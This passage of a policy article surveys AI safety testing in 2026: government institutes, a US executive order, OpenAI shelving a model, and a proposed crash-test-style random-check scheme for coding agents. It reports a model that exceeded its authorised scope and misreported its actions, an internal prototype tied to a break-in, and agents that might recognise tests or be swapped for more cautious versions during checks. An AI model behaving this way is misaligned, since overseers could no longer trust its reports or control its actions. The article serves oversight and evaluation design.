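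The institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to it by the time Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* was published. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the change fear that politicians could soften the center's findings, while supporters hope it will bring the center more influence and money.

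In June 2026, the president's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave other US agencies a role. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

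In August a White House official said the tests were ready but gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It makes sense to keep the hacking tasks secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers tune their models to the test. Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify, because without them a buyer can't tell what a model's having gone through the process means.

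METR is a private research group, so it too relies on developers' consent, as it did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

| Who tests or audits | Access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No |
| CAISSI and other US agencies | Voluntary | No |
| METR | Voluntary | No |
| European Commission | Compulsory | Yes, in the EU, with legal grounds |
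| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compulsory | No |

A draft bill from Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, the bill could create this federal power but end the Illinois audits, because it would also override state AI laws.

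### A release that OpenAI stopped

For now, the developer is usually the only one that can stop an American release. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

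Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested how it reported its actions. Both matter for agents, since a user who can't trust an agent's account of its work has to check everything.

This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can affect a commercial decision. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and decided how to respond to the results. Another company could have released a similar model, and the public might never have learned about the scores. Shelving a product also doesn't stop its developer from using the model internally, and an internal prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state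 regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Proposals for crash-test ratings

Several people have proposed borrowing more directly from car ratings. Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, used the history of car safety to argue that regulators would continue to lag behind without an independent auditing body. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Automatic Testing Mechanism (ATM)* describes a project hosted by the University of York to automatically calculate an NCAP-like rating for robots and other autonomous systems.

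The most prominent plan is to test AI products for children's safety. *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* (Duffy) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, is starting a Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products and set benchmarks for companies. The nonprofit's chief executive, James Steyer, hopes for a "race to the top", according to KEYT. Gruber (2026) quotes a Euronews report on a children's AI institute, also inspired by crash tests, that had not yet explained what a crash test for a chatbot would involve.

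Cost is one objection. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. That is cheap for short prompts, but at the $168 median cost of a Zero Energy run, it would come to about $500,000, or 5% of CAISSI's annual budget, for one model on one test. Cyber insurers might pay for some of this because they lose money when agents cause break-ins. Car insurers fund IIHS for a similar reason.

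A published test soon ends up in training data, but outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret one. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because those tasks were public. A rating body could use each set of tasks for a year, then publish and replace it. Critics would then find the mistakes, though only after the tasks had been used for ratings.

Conflicts of interest are already visible. The president of MLCommons, Peter Mattson, is also a senior engineer at Google, and the AI industry backs the Youth AI Safety Institute. Illinois developers will hire their own auditors. None of this proves bias, and Euro NCAP also takes money from carmakers that want their models rated. But Euro NCAP publishes its formulas and its tests measure impact speed, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging whether an answer was harmful.

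The last objection is that models change after testing. California and Illinois require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but a small change to an agent's instructions can matter too. AI testers have an advantage over car testers because they can repeat part of a test on every update. If an update makes an agent fail in 5% of the situations in a large test, rerunning 60 situations chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it fails. Sixty runs would cost about $10,000 even at the Zero Energy price.

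### Predictions and random checks for agents

AI developers could predict their agents' test results, as carmakers do for Euro NCAP, and an outside body could check a random sample. The scheme below is inferred from Euro NCAP's rules, and its numbers are invented.

A test grid for a coding agent could have ten kinds of task, three levels of permission, four conditions and two session lengths, which makes 10 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 240 cells. The four conditions might be no complication, an impossible task, hostile text in a file, and a ban on touching a live database. For each cell, the developer predicts how often the agent will break its limits. Green means the developer expects this in less than 1% of runs.

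The outside body then draws 20 green cells at random. It could run each cell 30 times, with different tasks of the same kind, and accept the prediction if the agent breaks its limits no more than once. A single run of each cell would show very little, because an agent that breaks its limits a fifth of the time would still have a four-in-five chance of passing.

| True failure rate in a cell | Chance of passing the check |
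|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 1% |

If the developer predicted green for all 240 cells and 24 of those predictions are false, the draw has an 89% chance of including at least one of the false ones. The check takes 600 runs, which would cost $60 at 10 cents each or about $100,000 at the Zero Energy price.

An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time in every cell would still fail at least one of the 20 checks about half the time. The penalty should therefore be proportional, as it is for a carmaker with good simulations, and a developer that passes 19 of 20 checks should keep 95% of its score. Developers would then have a reason to predict green only where the agent's failure rate is well below 1%.

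For this to work, the developer and the outside body would have to agree on the grid and on what counts as breaking the limits, defined so that a program can check it. The developer would have to submit its predictions before the draw. It would also have to hand over a fixed copy of the model with its instructions, tools and safeguards, because otherwise it could supply a more cautious agent for the checks than the one it sells. The outside body would need its own unpublished tasks and somewhere safe to run them, with the developer's logging switched off. Developers would also need a reason to care about the score, which large customers could provide by refusing to buy an agent without one.

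The scheme would fail if the agent recognised the tests, because both the prediction and the check would come from a sandbox. If the developer shared records from live use, checking the predictions against them would expose some of the false ones.

Testers also learn less from the grid than from a grid of speeds, because an agent that obeys a ban on touching the database may not obey a ban on sending email. The random checks support an estimate for the 240 cells but very little beyond them.

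For the cells with hostile text, the developer could instead predict how many attempts a skilled attacker would need to succeed, and the outside body could hire people to attempt the attacks.

Euro NCAP allows a car to perform better than its manufacturer predicted. Tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents would have to reverse this rule, so that a prediction fails if the agent turns out to be more capable than its developer predicted. An example would be an agent that breaks into a well-defended network after its developer predicted it couldn't.
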